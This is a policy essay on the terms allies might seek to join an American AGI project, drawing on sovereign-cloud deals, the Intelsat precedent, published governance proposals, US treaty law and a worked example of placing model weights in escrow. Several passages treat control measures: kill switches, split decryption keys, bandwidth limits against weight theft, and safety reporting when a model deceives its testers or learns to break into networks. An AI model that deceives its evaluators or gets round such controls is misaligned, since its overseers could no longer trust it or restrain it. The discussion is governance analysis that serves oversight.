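A European version would let Amazon keep its German company while directors approved by the German government made the decisions that matter in a crisis. The directors would need protection from dismissal that Amazon, as sole shareholder, could not override. German company law does not readily provide this, and the directors would still depend on Amazon for updates. But the arrangement would answer much of the American complaint, because a company could qualify by giving up control instead of changing its nationality.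 The draft Act has no such route to level 3, which an American-owned provider can reach only if the Commission first recognises the United States.

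## What allies would ask of an American AGI project

No allied government appears to have published the terms on which it would join an American AGI project. Anyone who wants to know those terms has to infer them from what allies buy today and from what researchers propose. The argument for using cloud terms as a template runs as follows:

1. Cloud terms reveal what allied governments need when they depend on American technology.
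2. Dependence on an American AGI project would be the same kind of dependence.
3. The three cloud guarantees are therefore a sound minimum for joining one.

### Testing the template argument

Cloud terms show some of what governments need, since governments have gone to trouble and expense to get European storage, European operators and some protection against a shutdown. But governments can only buy what suppliers offer, so the terms show much less about needs that no supplier would meet. Australia's top-secret cloud, for example, came with no public promise of continued updates, perhaps because no supplier would make one.

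Depending on an American AGI project would be only partly like depending on an American cloud provider. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which a state that controls leading AI models could exploit the states that use them. The controlling state could copy their data, restrict their service, withhold its best models, build its own values into the models it supplies, or demand worse terms of trade. Sovereign clouds address the copying of data and the loss of service, but barely address the rest. Unlike a database, a model that advises a trade ministry could favour American positions in every answer, and the ministry could not detect this from access logs.

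Refusing to join also does an ally more harm than refusing a cloud contract. A ministry that turns down AWS gets a cloud with fewer features. According to Abecassis and colleagues, a state that limits its use of frontier AI to avoid dependence risks "weakness", a widening gap in productivity, science and military power.

Refusing an American agreement would be expensive, which affects what allies can treat as a minimum term. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. In *The Moonshot*, a policy essay written just after the June suspension, Leicht (2026) guesses that a rival frontier project would cost its members $500 billion over four years, though he warns that his computing figures could be far off. Even if the project cost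 half that, many governments would sign an American agreement that lacked one of the three guarantees.

It is also unclear whether every ally needs all three guarantees. An ally that ran the model on its own machines would get data residency automatically. A close intelligence partner might not mind if the US government read some of its prompts. The cloud guarantees are a good starting list for a negotiation, but the argument doesn't establish that they are a minimum, let alone that they are enough.

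### Translating the three guarantees

Cloud customers mainly want to protect their own data, but partners in an AGI project would also care about the model weights, which belong to the project. The sovereign cloud guarantees therefore need rewriting.

**Residency** would mean that the project stores and processes a partner's prompts and outputs, and any records it derives from them, only in territory the partner has named, even during busy periods. The project would also need the partner's permission to train later models on those prompts. A model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, so a secret in the prompts could leave the country in the model's weights.

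The copy of the weights that serves the partner would have to be in the same territory, since otherwise the prompts would have to be sent outside it. But having the weights nearby would not by itself keep the service running, as the shutdown of Fable 5 in Stockholm showed.

**Local control** would mean that a body under the partner's law runs inference and decides who may use the model and for what, within safety limits agreed by both sides. Some of these limits are filters, separate programs that check prompts and answers, which a local operator could adjust. Others are trained into the model's weights. Suppose a Dutch water authority asks the model to attack a copy of its flood-barrier controls to find weak points before an attacker does. If a filter blocks the request, the operator can make an exception. If the model itself refuses, somebody has to retrain it, so the partner would need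 the right to do some retraining itself.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say that states that could never afford to train a frontier model could still control inference. They recommend combining that control with negotiated guarantees of access.

**Continuity** would mean assured access to the current model. The agreement would have to define "current", because the project could keep its best model for internal use and release a weaker one. A careful partner would ask for the most capable model the US government uses, within a fixed number of days after the government first uses it. It would also ask for reserved chips, since access is of little use if the partner has to wait three weeks to run the model. Finally, it would ask for permission to keep running the last version it received if new ones stopped.

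The project might have good reason to delay a dangerous model, so the clause could allow any delay that also applied to American agencies outside the project. Delaying it only for foreigners would repeat part of what happened in June 2026.

How much a delay matters depends on the user. A pensions office could manage with a six-month-old model, but a cyber-defence agency might not if its attackers had a newer one.

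### How Intelsat shared control

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers Intelsat as a precedent, though other researchers often choose the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964, that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Its members twice negotiated how much control the United States would share.

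Intelsat members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted. A cap on new members' votes kept the US share from falling below 50.5%.

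For fourteen important kinds of decision, the United States also needed allies with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without Europe. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

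COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose, managed the satellite network. Members got satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to inventions and technical data. Their companies got contracts in proportion to the country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. Each member could also own the ground stations on its soil, much as an ally could run inference in its own data centres. But a ground station was useless without the shared satellites, as those data centres would be without the model.

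The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. From 1973, the resulting agreements capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

Allies should be careful about copying that bargain. Negotiators in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe could wait. An American lead in AGI might grow, especially if the models speed up AI research. In that case, allies would have the most bargaining power before they signed, and a promise to renegotiate later would help them little.

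Satellites also posed an easier security problem than AGI would, because armed forces had their own separate systems. Even so, American arms-export rules kept some technical information from Intelsat. The same AGI model would be useful for both military planning and payroll, so the project could hardly divide it into military and civilian versions.

The United States depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, when it could build satellites alone. It now needs chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan.

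### Four proposals and what they offer

#### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules on training, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

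Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) centers on giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States make the rest. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no votes, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the model, what values it has, and when the project deploys it or releases its weights.

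That requirement constrains the United States less than it seems to. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders would together hold 67%, barely over two-thirds, so the United States would need all eight or some later members to pass a major decision. But shares held by companies carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision by itself.

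Forethought's second safeguard requires two-thirds of the founders to agree as well. Washington would then need five of its eight partners, however the shares were distributed. The summary of the plan includes this condition, but the draft treaty text mentions only the two-thirds vote by shares. An ally's lawyers should insist on adding it to the treaty.

Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, in other founders' territory. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project.

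Even so, the plan gives members no right of access to the current model. They could buy access to whatever models the project opened to customers, as could any non-member that followed the rules. Members could also buy advanced chips. The draft doesn't specify how the project would divide computing time among members. That appears to be an ordinary decision, which Washington would control.

A kill switch wouldn't fill this gap, because Germany could use it to stop the project but not to make the project serve Germany. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

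#### A US-led allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The members would order the next generation of AI chips together, build a cluster, train one model as a pilot and then decide whether to pay for a bigger one. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

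Belfield thinks allies would be unlikely to get votes. Washington would notify or consult them and then decide. They could bargain before joining, and complain or leave afterwards. He compares this arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that the United States developed with allies while keeping first access to its most advanced capabilities.

Belfield proposes two forms of access. Users in member countries could send questions to a central service, which would leave them as exposed as Anthropic's customers were in June. Or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would run the model and adapt it for local use. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad. Inspectors would check that no licensee copied the model or trained it to do something dangerous.

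The licensed version is the American-led proposal closest to a partner-operated cloud. It goes further than S3NS or Bleu because the licensee could retrain the product as well as run it, but the licensee would still depend on the United States for the next model.

#### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that AGI be developed by one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Bostrom thinks established property law would protect foreigners better than a new treaty would. The US government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. The companies could place data centres and model weights abroad to make seizure harder.

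Shares bring profits but not necessarily influence. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share has 1,000. Suppose one share in a hundred is a founder's share and the rest are ordinary. A Norwegian fund that owned 20% of the company through ordinary shares would have less than 2% of the votes.

The model also gives allies only weak assurance of continued access. Bostrom accepts that the American government might restrict sales of advanced AI abroad, in which case Norway could collect dividends from an AI system that Norwegians were not allowed to use.

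#### A project without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, build frontier models together. Members would pool computing power, researchers and data. They would have guaranteed access to the results and govern the project collectively.

An ally could not get these terms from Washington just by asking, but the terms are a useful guide to what people in allied countries want when they design a project themselves. Researchers in France, Germany, Canada and South Korea helped write the plan, though they don't speak for their governments. KAIST, a South Korean university, publicised it in January 2026.

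The project would also be subject to American power, because the best chips are mostly American designs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and would therefore remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

The entries in the table are judgements about each proposal as its authors describe it.

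| Proposal | Residency | Local control | Continuity | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Half of computing power outside the US; no promise about prompts | Shared keys and kill switches, but no local operator | Paid access to models the project opens; no right to the best one | Votes on major decisions, profits, chips, a promise to respect sovereignty |
| Belfield: allied partnership | Only if the project transfers weights | Licensed local operator, with inspections | Access for members, but the US comes first | Consultation, shared costs, freedom to leave |
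| Bostrom: open investment | Some data centres and weights abroad | Little, short of seizing local assets | None against US export limits | Profits and shareholder votes |
| Abecassis and colleagues: bridge powers | Computing mainly in member states | Shared among members | Guaranteed access, but exposed to US chip controls | Collective government of the whole project |

None of the three American-led proposals guarantees allies the current model, though the events of June 2026 suggest that allies would put this term first. One reason may be that all three predate the suspension. Another is that they were written mostly to prevent a dangerous concentration of power or an arms race, not to secure reliable service for allied ministries.

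### What cloud terms leave out

#### A say in training and deployment

A partner in an AGI project might reasonably want a vote on how the model is trained, even though a cloud customer doesn't expect one on what Amazon develops next. Training decisions determine what the model can do and whose instructions it follows. Forethought's draft would let members set limits on the model's values, for example to prevent it from being loyal to a single country or person.

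A vote on deployment would also matter to an ally that never used the model. If the project released a system that could do most office work, Canadian unemployment could rise even if the Canadian government had not bought it. But voting on everything would slow the project down, so Forethought limits allies' votes to major decisions. Its list of those decisions leaves out the start of a training run, though that may be the last point at which allies could easily object.

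#### Safety information

Cloud companies tell customers about outages and security breaches. In an AGI project, the most important warnings would be about the model itself, for example that it had learned to break into secure networks or had deceived its testers.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes how to handle such warnings in a project run by the US government. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in the computing power used for training, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, the paper suggests a channel modelled on one that American agencies have used for urgent threats since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

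Her reports on dangerous abilities would go to the project's board, designated officials in the executive branch, and the teams for internal audit and risk monitoring, but not to any ally. She left allies out because she was describing a purely American project, but an ally could expect the same arrangement unless it asked for a different one. A country with a copy of the model in one of its data centres would need the warning as quickly as the White House, because its own engineers might have to switch the machines off.

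This may be one of the easier terms to get. Belfield points out that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. Britain could offer its testing of American models in return.

#### A share of the gains

A customer pays for a service and keeps whatever it earns by using it. A partner that had supplied capital, electricity or chipmaking machines would want part of the project's income too. Under Forethought's plan, the eight allied founders would hold 15% of the shares, or just under 2% each if they split them equally. A 2% stake in a company that could do most of the world's paid work would be worth a fortune.

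Money would not replace everything an ally could lose. If the project automated the work of German engineering companies, dividends could support the people who lost their jobs, but Germany would lose the skills that give it bargaining power. Intelsat's rule on contracts suggests a partial remedy, reserving a share of the work for members' companies as long as they are competitive.

#### Protection from the project itself

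Allies would want a guarantee that the project's power won't be used against them, and this term has the weakest precedent in cloud offerings. A cloud company can do little to a state beyond losing its data or closing its account. A government with AGI might read a partner's encrypted messages, disable its power grid or outmanoeuvre it in every trade negotiation.

Forethought's draft would commit members not to use AI to violate any country's national sovereignty. The principle is right, but the wording is too vague to settle a dispute. Allies already spy on each other, and Washington is unlikely to agree that reading a French minister's email violates French sovereignty. A more useful clause would name the forbidden acts, which might include launching cyberattacks on a partner's infrastructure, gathering intelligence from its prompts, and threatening to withdraw the model during an unrelated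 dispute over tariffs or fishing.

Allies have a historical reason to insist on minimum terms. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists. Belfield recalls that the United States excluded them from its decisions and refused them the bomb after the war. They had contributed when their help was most valuable and had much less to bargain with once the project succeeded.

### Are shared weights easier to steal?

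The most serious objection to giving allies the weights is that somebody will steal them. A thief needs only one copy and will target the country with the weakest security. Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder. Bostrom raises the same concern about any project with staff from many countries, particularly if some staff have diplomatic protection.

The risk that a hostile state steals the weights grows with the number of sites that hold them. As an example with invented figures, if the chance of theft from any one site were 2% a year and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft across nine sites in a given year would be about 17%.

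If the project sold access to its models, it would need many data centres for inference, as AI companies do now, and some would probably be abroad. The risk of adding an allied site should therefore be compared with the risk of running that network, not with the risk of keeping the models in a single vault in Nevada. Adding one allied site to thirty American ones would change the risk only slightly if the site were well guarded, but could change it a lot if it were badly guarded.

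Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important spy there, but Americans passed on secrets too.

Forethought's encrypted parts would help protect stored copies. A thief who broke into five of the nine founding countries still could not decrypt the weights. But security conflicts with continuity here, because an ally that wants continuity wants a running copy, and the weights must be in readable form for the chips to run the model.

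The members could reduce the conflict by sharing a few sites, perhaps one in Europe and one in East Asia, instead of building one in every capital. They could also limit how much data leaves each site, since a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces. If the weights filled two terabytes and the site could send out only ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them over that connection, even if nobody else used it. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so guards would still have to search bags.

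Washington would also worry that the ally itself could copy the model or retrain it to remove the safety limits, so it would probably demand the right to inspect. A government that had asked for local control would then have American inspectors in its most sensitive data centre. This need not be humiliating, since many states accept international inspectors at their nuclear plants, but it is far less sovereignty than the cloud brochures describe.

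Belfield's alternative is to keep all the clusters in the United States. This is probably safer against theft, but it removes much of the protection against an American order to stop. Neither side can settle the question on security grounds alone, because a model that one government can withdraw overnight is also a security risk for everyone who depends on it.

### A partner that cannot leave

Cloud customers can threaten to switch providers, even if switching is slow, and that gives a provider a reason to keep its promises. A junior partner in the only successful AGI project would lack this leverage because it would have no other project to join.

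Joining could close off an ally's alternatives to the project. Under Forethought's proposal, members would agree not to train models above a certain size, initially 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, unless the project approved. The rule is meant to prevent a dangerous race and may be a good one, but a country that left after five years would have no frontier developer of its own.

Washington may want exclusivity for other reasons. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about the Pax Silica alliance, which now has 24 members. According to the draft, countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target appears to be a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent allied project. Reuters obtained the draft but could not establish whether the department would send it.

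A government that could not easily leave the project would want to agree on exit terms before it joined. It could ask to keep the last weights it had received and the chips to run them, and to get back some of its capital. Belfield's partnership would decide on each new cluster separately, roughly every one or two years, so an ally could pay for one generation at a time instead of paying everything at the start, and keep some leverage between payments.

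How long an ally can put pressure on the project depends on what it contributes. The Netherlands could do so for years, because the chipmaking machines it supplies need spare parts and servicing, whereas a country that gave only money would lose its leverage once the project had spent it.

### Do Europe's buyers speak for other allies?

The evidence on cloud terms comes mainly from the EU, but the countries that matter most to an AGI project may have different priorities. None of them has published a list of demands, so the following is inference from their situations.

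**Japan and South Korea** rely on the United States for their defence against China. Belfield doubts that they could replace this protection if Washington threatened to withdraw it. Both joined Pax Silica before the EU did. They would probably be slower than France to make legal immunity from American orders a condition of joining an American AGI project. But they are also investing in their own models, and South Korea is a leading maker of memory chips for AI systems. They might care more about contracts for their industries and a secure supply of processors than about who employs the system administrators.

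Britain already shares its most sensitive intelligence with the United States, so data residency may matter less to it than continuity of access. When it lost access to Anthropic's models in June, it reportedly asked for an exemption for itself rather than a general rule, which suggests it thinks its special relationship is worth more than a treaty.

**Canada** has the same intelligence ties but a worse relationship with Washington. Leicht lists Canada, the EU and Australia as likely members of a rival project, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The president has recently threatened Canada with tariffs, so its government might make protection from the project's power its top request.

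Continuity is the only demand likely to appear on all these lists, because any of these governments could lose access to the current model whatever its relationship with Washington. Residency and local control look more like European priorities, or at least terms that other allies might trade for something else.

These differences would help the United States. Leicht expects it to approach allies one at a time and offer a country such as Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls if it stays out of a rival coalition. The United States could use the same method to get favourable terms for its own project. The European governments that negotiated over Intelsat bargained as a bloc to avoid this, and Forethought recommends that allies form a coalition before they talk to the United States. To do so, Japan, Canada and Germany would first have to agree on which guarantees they would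 give up.

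## Which terms could bind the United States

A credible commitment is a promise that still holds after circumstances change, either because keeping it remains in the promiser's interest or because the other side can enforce it. Suppose an American AGI project needs Norwegian hydroelectricity, and the president promises Norway permanent access to the model in return. The president may mean it, but six years later new power stations in Texas meet all the project's needs, another president is in office, and the two governments are fighting over tariffs. Norway will probably keep its access only if cutting it off would hurt the United States in some way, or if somebody can stop the new president from doing it.

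### Why a company's promise does not bind its government

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so Microsoft's promise to fight an order in court does not stop the US government from issuing one. American courts also generally excuse a company from delivering what the law forbids it to deliver, so the customer may not get damages.

An ally could ask the US government itself to sign the contract, which would help a little. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable to several savings banks after Congress abolished a favourable accounting rule that regulators had promised them. But the banks won only the right to claim money, not the return of the rule. An allied government that had lost its cyber-defence model could likewise spend years suing for compensation while it went without the model.

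### Five legal instruments

The table lists the main legal instruments in roughly ascending order of strength. The speeds are estimates.

| Instrument | Who can revoke it | How fast | What the ally is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | The company, under its own terms or on a government order | Hours | At best a claim for damages, often with a low cap |
| Export licence or standing exemption | The department that issued it | Days for a licence, days or weeks for an exemption | Whatever has already arrived, still subject to US re-export rules |
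| Executive agreement | The president, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal | At once, or after a notice period | A diplomatic complaint |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Usually months or years | Rights that American judges can enforce until repeal |
| Treaty | The president by withdrawing, or Congress by passing a conflicting law | Often a year for withdrawal | A claim under international law for earlier breaches |

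#### Licences and the AUKUS exemption

An export licence lets a company supply a particular item to a particular customer, and the department that granted it can revoke it. A standing exemption is more durable because nobody has to apply each time. The best precedent is the exemption for AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Congress authorised an exemption from arms export licensing for trade among the United States, Britain and Australia in a defence law of December 2023. Under the US State Department's (2025) *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, approved organisations in the three countries can send each other most military goods and technical data, including some classified items, without a licence. More than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined by the end of 2025. A similar exemption for AI could let approved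 laboratories and agencies in allied countries receive a model's weights.

The AUKUS exemption also has limits that an ally should expect to meet again. It does not cover anything on the department's Excluded Technology List. It also applies only within the three countries, so a British company that uses American technical data to make a radar part still needs American authorisation to send the part to Poland. In 2025, however, the department added a separate exemption for supporting the three countries' armed forces.

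The State Department can change the list without going back to Congress. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* says the department will review it every year for the first five years. Those reviews could lengthen or shorten the list. The original exemption took effect 12 days after publication, and the 2025 changes took effect on the day they were published, so a new exclusion could presumably take effect just as quickly.

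An exemption of this kind might not have helped allies in June 2026. The Commerce Department imposed a new licence requirement on one company by letter, and it could try to do the same to a company covered by an exemption. To prevent that, Congress would have to write into the law that such a letter cannot override the exemption.

#### Executive agreements

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, distinguishes agreements that a president makes alone from those that Congress approves. A president can end the first kind without Congress. Courts have also ranked the first kind below federal statutes on matters that the Constitution gives to Congress, including foreign trade. If a president promised Japan, without Congress's approval, not to use export controls against it, the next president could still use them under the export-control law.

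An agreement that Congress approves by ordinary majorities has the same force as a statute. In 2018 the Justice Department nevertheless argued that the president could leave NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, without asking Congress, because the law that approved it did not restrict withdrawal. No court tested the argument, since a new agreement replaced NAFTA. An ally should therefore ask Congress to restrict withdrawal in the law that approves their agreement.

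Even a notice period can be useful, because it gives a new president time to cancel a withdrawal. The 1948 law that let the United States join the World Health Organization requires a year's notice to leave. Trump announced a withdrawal in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it before the year was up. Trump gave notice again in January 2025 and was still president a year later, when the United States left.

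#### Statutes and treaties

A treaty is the hardest of these promises to obtain because it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. It ranks equally with federal statutes if it is self-executing, meaning that judges can apply it without a further act of Congress. If such a treaty conflicts with a statute, American courts apply the more recent of the two.

This rule could favour an ally at first. A self-executing treaty signed in 2027 would prevail over the export-control law of 2018 wherever the two conflicted. But Congress could pass a new law in 2028 that prevailed over the treaty. The United States would still be in breach under international law, but an American judge would apply the new statute.

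If the treaty is not self-executing, the ally has less to rely on from the start. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the conviction of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, and President George W. Bush told the Texas courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that, because Congress had not turned the obligation into domestic law, neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum bound Texas, which executed Medellín that year.

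American courts give "great weight" to the executive branch's reading of a treaty, so they would probably accept the administration's interpretation of a vague national security exception. A treaty cannot spend federal money by itself, so if an ally wanted its capital back on leaving the project, Congress would have to appropriate the refund.

The president's power to withdraw is the larger weakness. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually ended treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate, but during the twentieth they came to do it alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed their case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that Congress cannot even require the president to give it notice. Lawfare notes that an influential summary of American foreign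 relations law supports withdrawal by the president alone, provided that international law allows the withdrawal.

In January 2026 the White House listed 66 international organisations and treaties that the United States would leave, including the UN's main climate treaty (Ahmed 2026, *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback*). Withdrawal from that treaty takes effect a year after formal notice. But Just Security points out that Trump's memorandum defined withdrawal as ceasing to take part or to pay, which a government can do without waiting a year. The United States could treat an AGI agreement the same way, stopping deliveries of the model first and letting the notice period run afterwards.

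A statute may protect an ally from a hostile president better than a treaty would, because the president can leave a treaty but cannot repeal a statute. Congress, however, can repeal the statute without breaking any promise to the ally. Congress also often lets the president waive such restrictions in the interest of national security, and a broad waiver would make the statute nearly worthless.

An ally should therefore ask for both a treaty and a statute. The treaty would make a cut-off a breach of international law, and the statute would bar officials from using export controls or sanctions to cut the ally off, even if the president had left the treaty. Similarly, the defence law that authorised the AUKUS exemption forbids the president to leave NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that provision, and the Justice Department's 2020 opinion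 suggests that a president would call it unconstitutional. A limit on export controls would have a stronger legal basis, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

All of this relies on Americans to enforce American promises. In 1884 the Supreme Court wrote that a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments which are parties to it". An ally can at least try to make keeping those promises serve the United States' interest.

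### What an ally can hold or withhold

#### Weights, machines and keys

An ally's most direct protection is to hold the weights and the computers that run them. Washington could still forbid the ally to use them, but it would have to enforce the ban on a foreign government that could already run the model itself.

Keys are a weaker form of possession. A key to the ally's own files does not let it run the model, but a key to an encrypted copy of the weights is useful if the ally can use it without American consent. Bostrom also mentions a scheme in which several key holders must act together to disable critical AI chips. Like the kill switches in Forethought's plan, this scheme might deter Washington from breaking its word but could not restore the ally's access.

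#### Trading partners can retaliate

Allies also supply hardware the project needs. Brookings lists lithography systems, which print the patterns on chips, along with optics, high-bandwidth memory and other equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea. If Washington cut off the Netherlands, the Dutch government could stop ASML from exporting or servicing its lithography machines.

This would take effect slowly, because American AI companies would keep the chips they already had and chip factories could run their existing machines for some time. The Dutch would have lost access to the model within hours. They would also harm ASML and the factories that use its machines, which make chips for Europe too.

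The United States could retaliate. Its export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Brookings expects that Washington might also attach conditions to sales of advanced processors, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to apply pressure. It advises allies not to treat their supplies as leverage at all, because that would invite a confrontation. This is sensible advice about tone, but American dependence on those supplies does little to protect an ally if Washington is sure that the ally will never withhold them.

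An agreement could make an ally's response automatic, which would be less provocative because neither side would have to make a new threat. If access to the model stopped, the ally's duties to supply machines, maintenance or electricity would stop too.

Hosting data centres gives allies their quickest way to respond. If a tenth of the project's computers were in Norway and the Norwegian grid operator disconnected them, American users might notice the same day. Bostrom suggests that host countries could seize the data centres as a last resort. They could do this only once, and they would get the chips but not the model if the weights were encrypted.

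Leicht argues that no interdependence truly binds an administration like the current one, which he thinks acts on immediate domestic concerns with little regard for later costs. The June suspension only partly supports his argument, because the loss of service to Americans was one reason to end it quickly. Costs that Americans feel at once may therefore influence such an administration more than damage to an alliance. Leicht still considers mutual dependence and secure access deals allies' best hope, although he doubts they will always work.

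### What Britain secures by holding Trident missiles

Britain's nuclear deterrent is a useful test of how much control an ally gains by possessing American technology. Britain carries American-made Trident missiles on its own submarines. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* explains that the communications system for launch orders is entirely British and that no American lock or veto can prevent a launch. A submarine at sea can operate for months without outside support.

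Britain is therefore protected against a sudden cut-off, but it still depends on the United States for upkeep. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) reports that the missiles have to return to the United States every few years for maintenance by Lockheed Martin. Britain also buys the aeroshells it needs to produce its warheads from the United States. According to Forces News's summary of a paper by Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, Britain relies on the United States for test data and satellite communications as well.

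UK Defence Journal estimates that if American support ended tomorrow, British independence would not be genuinely at risk for several years, perhaps a decade or more. The upper end of that range looks optimistic if the missiles need American maintenance every few years, though Britain might be able to lengthen the time between services or learn to do some of the work. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are secret.

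The arrangement is also legally strong by the standards of such agreements. In 2024 the two governments extended the defence agreement behind it indefinitely, and its clauses make it difficult to terminate. Chatham House still sees a risk that the United States could ignore the agreement, or threaten to do so as leverage. Having the missiles gives Britain time to respond.

A copy of a model's weights would give an ally the same kind of time, and in one respect more of it, because files do not wear out. But a missile keeps most of its value while it works, because defences against it improve slowly, whereas an old model would lose value every month that rivals used better ones.

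### Weights in escrow: a worked example

Suppose the project agreed to deposit a copy of its best model in an ally's data centre every January and July. The ally would normally use the project's live service, and would switch to the latest deposit if that service stopped.

Besides the weights, the deposit would need to include the software that runs the model, the filters that check its answers, and instructions for operating it. The ally's engineers could check each delivery by putting the same few thousand questions to the deposited copy and to the live service. If the answers differed markedly, the project might have deposited an older or weaker model. This check is possible only while the live service is running, so the ally would have to do it on the day of delivery and not wait for a crisis.

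#### Who can open the deposit

To prevent the ally from opening the copy whenever it liked and the United States from keeping it shut, they could encrypt the copy and split the key into five parts, any three of which would open it. The United States would hold two parts, and the host ally and two other partners would hold one each.

Neither Washington nor the host could open the copy alone, and Washington alone could not block the others from opening it. But if the United States refused, the host would need both other partners, and Washington could leave it with an unreadable file by threatening one of them with tariffs. An ally already running the copy would avoid this problem and have staff who knew how to operate it, but the ally would have to persuade Washington to accept a greater risk of theft.

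#### How far behind the ally would fall

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167.

With deposits every six months, the latest would be at most six months old, so the ally would start 0 to 7 points behind, with an average of 3.5. The gap would then grow by 14 points a year.

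| Time since the cut-off | Gap if the cut-off came just after a deposit | Gap if it came just before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0 points | 7 points |
| Six months | 7 points | 14 points |
| One year | 14 points | 21 points |
| Two years | 28 points | 35 points |

GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 17 points. The ally would fall that far behind between nine and fifteen months after the cut-off.

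Deposits every three months would reduce the largest starting gap from 7 points to 3.5, but the gap would grow just as fast afterwards. An ally with limited bargaining power would probably do better to ask for more chips than for more frequent deposits.

These figures assume that progress is steady and that the project deposits its best model. If AI systems sped up their own development and the index rose twice as fast, every gap in the table would double. If the project kept a better model for its own researchers, the ally would start further behind than the table shows. An index point also does not represent a fixed amount of usefulness, and the same gap would matter far more in cyber-defence than in routine office work.

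Open-weight models would eventually make the deposit obsolete. If the best of them trailed the project by 18 months, they would match the ally's copy between 12 and 18 months after the cut-off. The escrow would cover the period in which the ally had no good substitute, which may be the most an ally should expect from it.

#### How many chips it would take

Running one copy of a model takes little hardware. If the weights filled two terabytes, they would fit on seven of Nvidia's Rubin processors, which have 288 gigabytes of fast memory each. About 16 processors would leave room for the intermediate calculations of many conversations at once.

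Serving a whole government takes far more processors. If a million officials each used 50,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, roughly a hundred pages of reading and writing, they would together use about 1.7 million tokens a second. If each processor handled 1,000 tokens a second, a rough assumption, the ally would need about 1,700 processors, or about 3,500 if it doubled the number to allow for busy hours and breakdowns.

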